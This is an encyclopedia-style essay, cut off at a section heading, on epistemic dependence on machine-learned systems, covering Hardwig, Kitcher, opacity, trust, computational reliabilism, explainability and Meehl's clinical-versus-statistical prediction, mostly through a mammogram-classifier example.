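# Epistemic dependence on machine-learned systems and the division of epistemic labour between humans and AI

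## What does it mean to depend on a machine for what you know?

Epistemic dependence means believing something on the basis of another person's or system's work, without having the full evidence oneself. A patient who believes that her irregular heartbeat is harmless because a cardiologist told her so depends on the cardiologist. She is part of a division of epistemic labour, in which people, and now computer systems, share the work of finding, checking, understanding and storing knowledge. Philosophers have examined such arrangements closely since the 1980s, under the name of social epistemology, and for most of that time the dependence they studied was between people.

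Machine-learned systems now read medical scans, translate letters, sort mail and answer questions on almost any subject. Their behaviour comes from fitting them to data or feedback, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. The people who act on the results often cannot check them, and frequently nobody can trace how the system reached them. Philosophers, medical researchers and computer scientists disagree about how to divide the work between people and such systems. Much of the disagreement depends on whether it can be rational to believe something one has no means of checking, a question that was asked about experts long before it was asked about machines.

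### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it. He began by listing beliefs of his own for which he had no evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

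In Hardwig's argument, person A has evidence for a proposition p. Person B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig held that B then has a good reason to believe p too, though a peculiar one. When B hears about A's evidence, the case for p gets no stronger, since that evidence already counted. And a chain of such appeals is worthless unless it ends with somebody who has the evidence. B's evidence is about A, namely that A has carried out the inquiry the question requires.

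Hardwig then considered the weakest position B could be in, where B has not done the inquiry, could perhaps never learn to do it, cannot judge A's evidence and may not even understand it. He argued that B's belief is still rational. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more than one person could learn, so if borrowed beliefs were irrational, every advance in the culture's knowledge would make its members less rational, which he considered absurd.

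Hardwig granted that a talented person can escape dependence on any particular expert by studying the subject, as Kant's maxim to think for oneself recommends. But someone who tried this in every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs about nearly everything. Asking other doctors whether a cardiologist is any good does not restore independence either, since it only adds more experts to the chain. Many readers find it hard to accept Hardwig's conclusion that a layperson may raise objections, but the expert has to judge whether they are any good, and the layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right.

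He did allow that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer on finding that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues, and can suspend judgement when the experts disagree. These exceptions all depend on facts about the expert's motives or peers, which matters when a machine takes the expert's place.

Outside their own specialty, experts depend on others for what they know, just as everyone else does. Hardwig's best-known example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles. One of the authors, William Bugg, described the work to him. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data, and five groups in different places went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting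 events to isolate 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the revisions to theory that gave the experiment much of its point.

Hardwig offered two answers to the question of who knows the result and left the choice to the reader. One is that a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that the community knows it, so each physicist may say "we know" but not "I know". The second answer keeps the old idea that knowing requires having the evidence, provided that somebody in the group has each piece of it.

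### Why a community should not all do the same thing

The physicists divided their work because the job was too big for one person. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explored a less obvious reason for dividing it by asking whether everybody should pursue the most promising line of research, supposing that everybody could.

Kitcher told a fable about chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives any individual the better chance, so, being rational, they all use it. Kitcher wrote that they "are still working on the problem," because only model-building would have solved it.

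The mathematics behind the story is short. Let each method have a ceiling on its chance of success, p₁ for X-rays and p₂ for models, and let extra workers bring the chance closer to the ceiling with diminishing returns, so that n people on the X-ray method succeed with probability p₁(1 − e^(−kn)). The constant k measures how quickly effort pays off. With N chemists in all, and on the simplifying assumption that the two methods never both succeed, the community does best when it puts

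n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

people on the X-ray method and the rest on models. Splitting the workforce beats concentrating it whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. Some invented numbers give a feel for the size of the effect. Take 100 chemists, ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, and k = 0.1. If all of them use the better method, the chance of success is 0.60. If 53 use it and 47 build models, the chance is 0.89.

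The chemists in the fable failed because each judged the methods separately and ignored what the others were doing. They might have done better if they had wanted personal credit. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, a chemist's chance of winning is the chance that their group succeeds divided by the size of the group, so some will leave the crowded method for the neglected one. With the numbers above, they split roughly two-thirds to one-third, and the community's chance of success is again about 0.89. This can fail when a method needs a critical mass of people before it yields anything, because a chemist who switches alone gains nothing and the whole community can stay stuck on one method.

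Kitcher's model optimistically assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when it arrives, but later work still supports his main point. The review *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* compares his model with several successors and traces many of the benefits of dividing cognitive labour to differences among the people involved. A source can therefore be the best choice for each person individually but a bad choice if everyone uses it.

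### How a machine-learned system gets its behaviour

A radiologist may read screening mammograms with the help of an image classifier, a program that takes in a picture and returns a label or a score. Its developers built the program from a large collection of past scans rather than from a description of what a tumour looks like. Each scan was labelled "cancer" or "no cancer" on the basis of a biopsy, years of follow-up or the judgement of other radiologists. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines a prediction task as a space of inputs, a space of labels and a loss function, which is a rule that turns the gap between a prediction and the true label into a number.

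The program is a very long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. These usually start at random values, so the scores are worthless at first. In a simplified training step, the classifier receives a scan whose label is "cancer" and returns a score of 0.30. A common loss function takes minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct label, which gives 1.20 for a score of 0.30 but only 0.11 for a score of 0.90. An optimisation procedure then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this over the whole collection of scans many times. Finally, the developers run the classifier on scans they held back from training, count the errors, and choose the score above which it will flag a scan for attention.

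Training on feedback works in a similar way. A chatbot's developers first fit a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Then people, or other programs, score its answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In both cases the behaviour comes from the examples and the scores. If the labels are wrong, or the scans all come from one make of scanner, the finished system's behaviour will reflect that.

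The workings of the resulting system are hard to follow, even for the people who built it. This difficulty is usually called epistemic opacity, and the standard definition comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to accept its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through too many steps for any person or group to retrace. He thought that such methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise".

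The difference between the two grades matters in a hospital. The radiologist may not know how the scanner's X-ray tube or detector works, but an engineer does, and the radiologist could learn. The engineer is no better placed than she is to explain the classifier's score. He can print out every weight and repeat the arithmetic for any one scan on a computer, but he still won't know which features of the tissue produced the score or whether they were good ones to rely on. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, calls a process opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. On that reading, opacity depends partly on how much checking a good result is worth.

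*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) describes a 2018 experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues that shows the kind of thing an opaque process can hide. They designed a small round sticker that looks to a person like a jumble of bright colours. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the picture "toaster", more or less regardless of the lighting, the camera angle or what else was in view. The experimenters suspected that training had rewarded picking out the most striking item in a picture, and that the sticker was more striking than any real object, but exactly why it worked was still not entirely clear.

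Philosophers disagree about where opacity comes from. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that it comes in degrees, while Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of it, especially in machine learning, does not come from observers' limitations. Human minds are also often opaque to one another and to themselves, as Schliesser points out. For example, an experienced radiologist who says that a shadow "looks wrong" cannot list everything that went into the impression.

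### Reliance, trust and deference

The radiologist can depend on the classifier while holding different attitudes to it. The least demanding is reliance, which means acting on an output. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives everyday examples of people relying on a ticket seller to process their ticket before the train leaves, on a microwave door to open, and on the tide to peak at half past eight. They act on the supposition that these things will happen, but they need not believe it and may not notice that they are relying on anything.

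Philosophers usually treat trust as reliance plus something extra. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas disappointment is the fitting response when someone we merely relied on lets us down. Philosophers have not settled what the extra element is. Baier thought it was an expectation of goodwill, but a confidence trickster counts on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Accounts based on a rational assessment of the other party have trouble explaining a small child's trust in a parent. Accountability matters most for the division of epistemic labour, so to trust someone here means to rely on them and to expect that one can hold them to account.

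Trust of this kind normally extends to instruments indirectly, through the people who understand them. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and scientists who use an instrument they do not understand trust the colleagues who do. Koskinen argues that an essentially opaque classifier breaks this arrangement, because not even its developers understand it well enough to take full responsibility for its results. Ferrario sees less of a problem because he treats trust as a property of reliance, roughly how little monitoring it involves, and in that sense people can trust a machine. The disagreement is partly about the definition of trust. It is also about whether anything else can do what accountability does between people, which a new definition would not settle.

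Deference goes further than reliance in another direction: it means adopting the other party's judgement as one's own. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when people should defer to an AI system over human experts, and whether its verdict should then replace their own reasons or join them. (Whether a system could itself count as an expert is a further dispute, in which Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, hold that the categories of instrument and expert need not exclude each other.)

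The radiologist can take all three attitudes in a single morning. She relies on the classifier when she starts with the scans it has flagged. She trusts the colleague who tested it on the hospital's own patients. She defers to the classifier when she sees no tumour on a scan herself but comes to believe there is one because the classifier gave it a high score.

### Three models of the division

Proposals for dividing the work between people and machine-learned systems mostly follow one of three models.

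In subordination, one side's judgement settles the matter. An email filter that deletes suspected spam before anybody sees it makes its user subordinate, at least for those messages. If the same filter is set to mark suspicious messages and leave them in the inbox, the filter is subordinate, because the user decides. A description of "subordination" therefore needs to say which side is subordinate, since people who object to it may have opposite arrangements in mind. Practice can also differ from the official arrangement. A radiologist who has the authority to overrule a classifier but never does is in effect subordinate to it.

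Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that a person and a system together do better than either does alone. Suppose a birdwatcher hears a song in a wood and uses an app that compares it with thousands of recordings. The app offers two likely species. The birdwatcher, who glimpsed the bird and knows which of the two lives in woodland at that time of year, picks one. Over a season, the pair might well name more birds correctly than either would alone. Ferrario and colleagues stress that complementarity is a claim about performance, namely that the pair makes smaller errors than the better of its two members on a given task and a given set of cases. The claim can be false even when the person and the system cooperate well.

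Mutual dependence means that people need the system's outputs and the system needs people's knowledge, labels or checks to stay reliable. Drivers in an unfamiliar city need a navigation app to find a clear route, and the quality of the app's routes depends on position data from drivers' phones and people's reports of closed roads. In science, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) describe how neuroscientists work with machine learning and argue that it does not displace the human participants.

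Complementarity concerns how good the joint result is, while mutual dependence concerns what keeps each side reliable over time. People sometimes present these two models as rivals, but both can hold at once, and either can hold without the other. Suppose that radiologists' labels and corrections keep the classifier accurate as scanners and patients change, and that the radiologists need the classifier to get through the day's scans. The two sides then depend on each other, but there is no complementarity if the classifier alone reads the scans better than any radiologist does with its help. Conversely, a radiologist and a classifier might together outperform either one alone in this year's test, even though the radiologist's unaided reading would be no worse if the classifier were withdrawn.

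Subordination concerns who decides, which is a separate matter from how well the human and the machine perform together. If a hospital gives the radiologist the final word over an AI system, the pair may or may not outperform both the radiologist and the system working alone.

### What is new about depending on a machine

Much of this would also apply to a human colleague. Hardwig showed that people took the word of sources they could not check long before any of those sources were machines, so dependence alone is no objection to machine-learned systems. Depending on a machine still differs from depending on a colleague in four ways.

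One difference between depending on a machine and depending on a human expert is scale. A radiologist reads scans for one hospital or a few, while copies of one classifier can run in hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

When many people rely on the same machine-learned system, they share its errors. A second opinion from a radiologist is worth having because two radiologists who trained in different places tend to miss different tumours, whereas a second copy of the same classifier will miss exactly what the first one missed. Asking another expert, the layperson's usual check, then fails without anyone noticing. A community whose members all consult one system has also given up the spread of effort that Kitcher recommended.

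Opacity is also a bigger problem when we depend on machines than when we depend on people. Human experts hesitate, contradict themselves and give reasons that another expert can challenge, and Lange argues that AI systems lack these markers of failure. In an interview that Schliesser quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao similarly complained that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately and usually give no good sign of how sure one should be.

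Finally, nobody can hold the classifier itself to account. A hospital can question, retrain or dismiss a radiologist, and she knows it. When she uses a classifier, the hospital can hold her responsible for how she used it and the developers responsible for how they built and tested it. But Hardwig's chain of appeals was supposed to end with somebody who had the evidence. The developers have evidence that the classifier is usually right, though they may be no more able than the radiologist to explain why it flagged a particular patient's scan.

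## What could justify believing an output that nobody can trace?

Suppose the classifier gives a high score to a mammogram in which the radiologist can see nothing wrong. Nobody can trace the calculation for her, so if she is justified in believing that there is a tumour, the justification must come from something else. Philosophers have looked for it by comparing such systems to measuring instruments, experts and witnesses. In a more recent proposal, which does without these comparisons, the only questions are whether the process behind the output is reliable and what would count as good evidence that it is.

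### Is the classifier an instrument?

A nurse who reads 39 degrees off a mercury thermometer believes that the patient has a fever, and nobody expects her to explain why mercury expands. If a classifier is just another instrument, the radiologist is in the same position. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks, like the classifier's), but argues that their justification for relying on instruments does not extend to it.

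Some instruments exploit a physical process. A Geiger counter holds a voltage across a tube of gas. When a particle of ionising radiation enters the tube, it knocks an electron loose, that electron knocks others loose, and the cascade produces a pulse that the device counts. As long as the voltage is high enough, the pulse has to follow. People can rely on such a device without understanding it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody had an adequate theory of refraction, and alchemists used litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. They needed careful tests to find out under what conditions the device worked, but the physical process then made it work whenever those conditions held.

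The classifier's reliability does not come from the physical machine it runs on, because a person with enough time could do the same arithmetic on paper and get the same score. X-rays pass through the patient's breast, hit a detector and become the pixels that the classifier takes in. This causal chain gives the radiologist a reason to rely on the image. But the step from the image to "cancer" rests on a statistical pattern that training found in old scans, and no law of nature ensures that the same pattern goes with cancer at the next hospital.

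Other instruments carry out a procedure that people designed from theory. Physicists have no general formula for the motion of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, so they have a computer approximate it in many small steps. Nobody checks all the steps. But physicists can defend the equations, mathematicians can defend the method of approximation, and both can say when it will break down. Duede thinks this is enough to justify believing the result. The classifier's engineers know the arithmetic, but they cannot say what rule about tumours the weights express, or whether they express one at all, so they cannot work out in advance where the rule would fail.

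The argument is convincing, though litmus suggests a limit to it. Alchemists also relied on a correlation that they had tested and could not explain, and it would be odd to call them unjustified. But litmus that turns red in vinegar in Prague will do the same in Paris, whereas a classifier that works in one city may not work in the other. Calling the classifier an instrument is harmless, but it gives no reason to think that past tests hold for the next patient.

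### Could it be an expert or an authority?

The radiologist might instead treat the classifier like a senior colleague with a better eye. Whether it can have that standing depends on what an expert is. In 2001 the epistemologist Alvin Goldman proposed that experts have many more true beliefs about their domain than most people do, or fewer false ones, along with the skill to answer new questions in it. A classifier can't meet a definition like this unless we are willing to say that it has beliefs.

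Functional definitions identify an expert or epistemic authority by what it does for the people who consult it. David Coady defines an expert as someone to whom laypeople can go for accurate answers, and Goldman later endorsed views of this kind (Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). Rico Hauswald goes further. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald found that people already defer to sources that have no beliefs or give no testimony, and redefined epistemic authority so that AI systems can hold it as well as humans.

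On Jäger's definition, A is an epistemic authority for S, in a given domain and at a given time, if and only if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach S's epistemic goals in that domain, thanks to being in a substantially better epistemic position than S. The goal might be true belief, knowledge or understanding, and A can be an authority with respect to one of these but not the others.

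The details matter for the radiologist. Somebody who is right 80 per cent of the time is not normally an authority for somebody who is right 78 per cent of the time, in Jäger's example, so a classifier with a slight edge over her is not an authority for her, although it may be one for a trainee. A much better classifier could be an authority for her on whether there is a tumour, but it would not help her understand why. (How much weight she should give to an authority's verdict is a further question.)

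"Prepared to help" fits a program awkwardly, since a program is neither willing nor unwilling. Jäger allows that instruments and theories can have authority, but takes the authority of the people behind them to be more fundamental. This works well for a tide table, whose compilers knew how to calculate tides, but less well for a classifier whose developers may be unable to read a mammogram, because they cannot have passed on a superiority they lacked.

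*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the knower, to argue that expertise requires accuracy as well as understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. However, when a person successfully makes such a system part of their own work, the two form a hybrid that can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, questions about trust and any duty to defer concern the hybrid.

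Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a harsher case about language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe text generation as a walk through a network of words, with learned probabilities governing each step, and hold that nothing in the process distinguishes true continuations from false ones.

AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket denial of understanding. No existing text contains the proof of an open problem, so the system has to construct a long argument in which every step is valid. Quattrociocchi and colleagues allow that outside mechanisms can constrain what a language model produces, and a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof, is one such mechanism. But a checker only rejects bad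 proofs. The system still has to propose good ones often enough, and when a mathematician does that, others take it as a sign of understanding. Someone who still denies that the system understands can test for further abilities, such as explaining in simpler terms why the theorem is true or working out what else the method would prove. If a system had all of these abilities, the denial would rest on a view about minds and would no longer help much in deciding which sources to consult.

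The proofs do little to help the radiologist, though, because people can check them instead of believing the theorems on the system's authority. Duede, following Hardwig, similarly argues that a human expert's reputation counts only as a sign that good reasons exist and that somebody can examine them. A classifier's score comes without such reasons, and even if the classifier has reasons of some kind, its opacity prevents anyone from evaluating them. Appealing to the hybrid of radiologist and classifier does not help either, because nothing she understands about breast tissue explains why the score was high when she saw nothing.

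### Can anyone take its word for it?

People also believe things simply because somebody told them. Most philosophers hold that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which Bell notes that present AI systems probably lack. Ori Freiman has coined the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony. Bell would rather keep the old concept and reason about AI systems *as if* they were testifiers, the way scientists use a model that resembles its target in some respects but not others. This method works only if one keeps track of how AI systems differ from testifiers.

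A machine's output differs from human testimony in an important way. Some of the philosophers Jäger discusses hold that telling somebody something is more than giving them evidence, because the speaker also invites the hearer's trust and takes on the job of answering challenges. If a colleague tells the radiologist that there is a tumour, and somebody asks her how she knows, she can refer them to the colleague. If the finding came from the classifier, she has nobody to refer them to. A chatbot would produce an answer, but that answer would itself need justification.

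Treating a system as a witness can also bring it into conflict with human witnesses. In *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, Pozzi (2024) examines software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. A doctor may by default believe the score over what the patient says, and therefore withhold a prescription. The patient cannot cross-examine the score. Pozzi argues that this can be an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to the patient as a source of knowledge, whether or not the score is accurate.

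Koskinen has worked out what the lack of an answerable speaker means for science. Her argument has five premises:

1. Scientists who work together depend on contributions from colleagues that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This dependence is acceptable only if they can trust those colleagues, and if training, peer review and record-keeping give them grounds to do so.
3. Only agents whom others can hold responsible are candidates for trust of this kind.
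4. Scientists may therefore rely on an instrument they do not understand only if somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves their trust.
5. Nobody understands an essentially opaque AI system well enough to take full responsibility for it.

So scientists who use such a system to establish their results depend on something outside the network of trust. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of this dependence, which is a weaker claim than saying the science is bad.

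Scientists need to trust each other, not just rely on each other, because a colleague could fake data, cut corners or steal ideas, and everyone depends on everyone else's honesty. Research also involves value judgements. Someone who designs a screening study has to decide how many false alarms are worth one more detected cancer, and colleagues who cannot retrace that decision have to trust that it was acceptable. Classifiers contain similar trade-offs. Their developers choose the threshold, but nobody decided which rare tumours the classifier would miss in exchange for better results on common ones.

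Several replies try to include the machine among responsible agents. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard hold that a person and an instrument can form a single extended agent, provided that the person would notice if something went wrong. Koskinen objects that a scientist would probably notice a classifier labelling a seagull as a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the monitoring requirement because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that science holds memory to a higher standard than everyday life does, and that historians do not accept recollections as evidence without question. John Zerilli and colleagues think that critics demand more transparency from machines than from human decision-makers. Koskinen gives them a similar answer, that a scientific claim needs a public justification independent of the thought process that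 produced it.

Koskinen is right about science here, but her point may not be enough to support her conclusion. A published trial of the classifier on thousands of patients is also public, and anyone with the right training can criticize it. Such a trial justifies the score statistically but gives no reasons specific to the patient, and the dispute is about whether statistical justification is enough.

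People have also probably used instruments that nobody understood. According to Duede, nobody in Galileo's day could have explained refraction properly, but the people who made and used telescopes could answer for how they had ground and tested the lenses. More recently, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it works. People can apparently take responsibility for something they do not fully understand by taking responsibility for how they tested it, what they told its users and what they did when it failed.

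Ferrario and colleagues similarly place accountability in the arrangements around the system. They ask who answers for the outcomes, whether staff learn about the system's typical failures, whether anyone documents when staff override it, and whether users hear about updates. With such arrangements in place, the radiologist trusts people after all. She trusts the developers to have reported their tests honestly, and the hospital to withdraw the classifier if it starts missing cancers.

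Whether this would satisfy Koskinen depends on how much responsibility counts as full responsibility. At a minimum, somebody has to be able to detect the errors, and giving a radiologist the final decision does not guarantee that. The developers and the hospital mostly have to answer for the evidence that the classifier is reliable, so it matters what such evidence can establish.

### Reliability without a trace

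*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) argues that a researcher who believes a result because a reliable computer simulation produced it is justified in believing it, even if nobody can retrace the computation. The paper calls this view computational reliabilism. It is a version of Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates the theory with an espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too.

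Goldman did not require people to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require scientists to be able to say why they consider a simulation reliable and why the tests they cite are good tests. They call this a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit that they cannot say where it ends. The chain consists of evidence about the process, so it can support a result that nobody has examined, whereas Hardwig's chain of appeals ended with somebody who had the evidence for the claim itself.

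Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways agree. Their example is two epidemic simulations, one representing the individual inhabitants of Italy and the other representing populations linked by travel. The third is the history of which techniques have succeeded and failed, and the fourth is expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic, and they consider verification and validation stronger.

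In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types. A hospital could apply them to the mammogram classifier roughly as follows.

| Type of indicator | Questions about the classifier |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | How many cancers does it miss, and how many false alarms does it raise, at hospitals that supplied none of its training data? Do the scores stay stable when an image is slightly darker or noisier? Do other networks trained on the same scans flag the same patients? |
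| Fit with scientific knowledge and practice | Did the label "cancer" rest on a biopsy or on another radiologist's opinion? Did it cover harmless growths as well as dangerous ones? Does the threshold reflect an accepted balance between missed cancers and false alarms? |
| Scrutiny by scientists, users and the public | Have independent groups repeated the tests? Can radiologists report and dispute errors? Does anybody track the results after installation, and again after each update? |

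Durán insists that technical performance alone justifies little. A notorious example is a 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no criminal convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a system separates two groups, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. To check that it had not merely memorised its examples, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent. The result looked solid by technical standards. But whether somebody counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime, so no score could justify believing that a man is a criminal because of the distance between his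 eyes.

Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a system for predicting pneumonia patients' risk rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct because hospitals gave those patients more intensive care. Doctors, however, would take the score to mean the risk under ordinary care. If a hospital had relied on it to send patients with asthma home, it would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

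Durán concedes that he has no full answer to how the indicators rank or what to do when they conflict. Suppose the classifier performs very well by detecting a texture that no radiologist has noticed. It would do well on technical performance but badly on fit with existing knowledge. The texture might be a discovery or a quirk of the scanner, and while this is unknown, computational reliabilism gives no guidance on whether to believe the score.

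### Reliable for which patients, and for how long?

Calling the classifier reliable means that it is usually right over some class of cases, but every patient belongs to many classes. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Suppose in a test the classifier finds 90 per cent of all cancers, 94 per cent of those in women over sixty and 70 per cent of those in women with dense breast tissue. The patient is sixty-three and has dense tissue, so it is unclear which figure applies to her.

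A narrower class seems more relevant, but the narrower the class, the fewer cases anyone has tested. If one scan in a thousand resembles hers in the ways that matter, a test on 10,000 scans will include about ten such scans. Getting all ten wrong would raise the classifier's overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Even if it got all ten right, the true error rate for such scans could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because a classifier that is right 74 per cent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting ten in a row right.

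Defenders of computational reliabilism are aware of the problem. Ferrario and colleagues ask for separate results for the relevant subgroups, since a good average can hide failures in one of them. Durán accepts that some systems are only locally reliable. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated this. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best judgement. This disagreement does not prove that the system was wrong, but it does mean that a doctor in Seoul could not rely on the American record.

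However, developers can report results only for subgroups they have thought of, and Duede gives two reasons to expect problems in the others. First, training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use, so a good test result does not show which of these networks one has. Second, in many fields unusual cases are individually rare but common as a group, so even a large test will miss many of them.

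The other objection is that a system's past successes may stop being good evidence of its reliability when the hospital buys a new scanner, the developer releases an update, or younger women start coming for screening. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes computational reliabilism as frequentist, which would make reliability a matter of how often the system gets things right. Durán prefers to call reliability a propensity, meaning that the system *would* usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases if they arose. The patient needs a system with this propensity because she is a new case. But past successes are evidence of the propensity only if nothing important has changed. People know that the voltage matters to a Geiger counter's reliability and the colour of its casing doesn't, but nobody has a comparable list for the classifier.

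The best reply is to keep testing. Ferrario and colleagues recommend stress tests for foreseeable changes, tracking performance after installation, and rules for when the system should give no output or when people should not use it. Durán says a system that keeps failing no longer counts as reliable, but somebody has to notice the failures. A biopsy reveals a false alarm within weeks, whereas a missed cancer can take years to discover. Until then, the radiologist may keep believing the outputs of a process that is no longer reliable, and on Durán's definition those beliefs are unjustified even if she has been careful.

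### What would an explanation add?

Many computer scientists have tried to make outputs less mysterious by explaining them. LIME, a well-known method, builds a simple model of how a complicated system behaves on cases similar to the one being explained. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For a scan, a similar method produces a heat map of the areas that most affected the system's output.

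Explanations of this kind justify less than they appear to. Koskinen points out that a model built afterwards is not guaranteed to match how the original system reached its result. Duede observes that such methods estimate how the output would change if the input changed a little, and leave people to infer what the system was responding to. People don't have to infer a colleague's reasons this way, because they can ask her. Even a perfectly accurate explanation may give no reason to believe the output. If Wu and Zhang had listed every facial feature that their network used, the list would not have made those features evidence of crime.

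Explanations can also expose conditions under which a good record stops being relevant. In the pneumonia case, researchers spotted the asthma pattern because a simpler model trained on the same data contained it as an explicit rule. Accuracy figures would not have revealed it. Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read from the start. Duede sees promise in explanation methods even for opaque networks, because they amount to experiments on the network, but he thinks they are not yet robust.

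For now, tools that explain a classifier's output, such as heat maps, are better at giving grounds for doubt than for belief. If a heat map shows that a mammogram's high cancer score came from a metal marker that a technician left in the picture, the radiologist has good reason to disregard the score and recheck other scans with markers in them. If the map highlights breast tissue, she can rule out the marker, but she still does not know whether what the classifier picked up in the tissue is a sign of cancer.

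## If the machine is more accurate, should the person simply defer?

Suppose a hospital has tested the mammogram classifier on its own patients and found it right more often than the radiologist. She disagrees with it about a scan, cannot tell what it has detected, and must either send the patient home or call her back for a biopsy. It seems that the radiologist should act on the classifier's score, since otherwise she would be relying on the less accurate source. Psychologists proposed that people defer in this way long before there were classifiers, when the machine was often a list of points that a clerk added up.

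### The clinician and the formula

In the 1940s the psychologist Paul Meehl began comparing two ways of predicting what people will do. In what he called clinical prediction, a parole board, a law school or a psychiatrist studies somebody's file and forms an impression. In the other, a clerk puts the facts in the file into a formula or looks up how similar people fared. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers and a fixed set of data available to both methods. He thought that open-ended questions still needed a clinician. For the limited questions, he concluded in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* that the formula was never worse than clinical prediction and often better.

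The earliest comparison of human and mechanical prediction dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board on 21 facts, such as age, offence and whether they had held a job, giving a point for each favourable one. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men. Grove and Meehl report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's score at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the score covered everyone.

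Experts can have more information than a formula and still predict no more accurately. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. A formula that used only one aptitude score and the student's school grades was about as accurate for women and more accurate for men.

Grove and Meehl summarised 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a win only if the gap was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the remaining 64 were roughly even. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. Experience made little or no difference. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common,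 so they do not point to a kind of question that clinicians answer better. A 2006 review that Recht cites found much the same across 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52 per cent of them, clinicians did better in 10 per cent, and the rest were close.

### Why averages favour the formula

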